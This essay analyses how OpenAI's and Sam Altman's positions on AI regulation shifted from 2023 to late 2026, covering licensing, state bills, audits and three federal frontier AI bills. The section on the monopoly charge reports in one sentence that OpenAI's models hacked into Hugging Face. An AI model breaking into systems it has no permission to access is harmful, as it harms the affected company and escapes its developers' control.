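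Marcus described a Washington where officials had stopped voicing concern about AI and begun to play down its risks, which is consistent with Altman having adapted to the political climate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise contrasts the period when OpenAI openly advocated licensing with a later one when the federal government fought state regulation. Altman's position had shifted in the same direction.

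OpenAI had changed too. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly 20% of employees now worked in sales. Altman could have meant what he said in 2023, and the company's priorities could have changed afterward.

Three months after the hearing, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. It asked him to imagine the Space Race if California's aerospace industry had been caught up in state-by-state regulation.

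### Audits without approval

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at hacking than any before it. Trump officials who had dismissed AI's security risks then began to take them seriously, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). At about the same time, OpenAI became more willing to accept binding rules and endorsed an Illinois bill that required outside audits of AI developers. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of the company, was "pleasantly surprised".

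But OpenAI did not return to licensing. On 3 June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework based on recent state laws and a stronger role for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. That same week Altman was in Washington urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval of models before release, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wanted more money and scientists for government testing. The government could then examine models but, unlike the agency he had proposed in 2023, could not block them.

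President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release. The scheme was voluntary, and Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said it would take part.

The blueprint did include a testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted in an annotated copy that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also noted that OpenAI accepted liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits, but stated this as a single principle and left others to work out a usable standard. A company that wants credit for supporting regulation has reason to be vague about the expensive parts, though short policy papers often omit such details.

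### The monopoly charge returns

That summer OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Altman said that AI development might have to slow down. David Pearce, who had worked for state regulators in Louisiana, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense? ‘Please give me a monopoly’* (2026) that Altman was asking for protection. He used Stigler's theory to predict that the resulting rules would bring enough paperwork to entrench the current competitors. He wanted the courts to make OpenAI pay for the harm under existing law.

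Pearce was guessing what unwritten rules would contain, and a slowdown would restrain the leading companies first. In an August interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman himself warned against a future in which a handful of companies controlled AI. He had given Booker the same warning in 2023, and giving it required little of him.

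OpenAI's detailed proposal followed on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and said the rules should not entrench incumbents. Like the exemption OpenAI proposed in 2023, this limit would not help a newcomer that reached the frontier.

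*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists mandatory alignment checks before deployment among OpenAI's demands. Lehane's post describes a check that OpenAI had already introduced for its own Astra model, before wider use inside the company. The difference matters because a company can drop its own policy whenever it likes.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including ones on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement did little to help them pass, and according to Stanciuc, Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Lehane argued that states should keep acting until Congress did. In 2024, when Congress was just as inactive,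 OpenAI had cited the need for federal rules as a reason to oppose SB 1047.

In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, published that September, Altman said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected a "basic framework" for advanced AI and had not expected Congress to take so long. He attributed the failure to how fast the technology moves and how hard it is to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. He did not mention OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 or his own lobbying in June against mandatory approval.

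Less than a week after Lehane's post, OpenAI backed part of a federal bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require independent audits of the largest developers, and Obernolte's office said it would spare smaller ones by covering only those that spend heavily on AI research. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described the endorsement as OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of that kind.

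The legitimacy explanation fits the events of 2026 less well than the earlier episodes, because OpenAI was now supporting binding texts. Sincere concern or political adaptation could explain that support, since the same jump in capabilities alarmed the government and, by its own account, OpenAI. But the company was not simply following the White House, because in September it asked for mandatory rules while the administration's review of new models was still officially voluntary.

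### The bills before Congress in December

By early December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI's statement in September was about the original version, so it is not support for the revised one.

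The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. OpenAI has supported something like this in principle. Its founders suggested such a limit in 2023, and Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. However, under the bill a government agency could impose the limit. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

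Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Altman's original request, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman lobbied against this kind of requirement in June. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, which suggests that companies had much less choice about the voluntary review than before. If OpenAI opposed the bill on the grounds Altman gave in June, it would be rejecting the main thing he asked for in 2023, and the capture explanation would be harder to defend. OpenAI's support would be harder to interpret, because a company could want the bill to pass for protection, out of concern about its own models, or to stay aligned with the White House.
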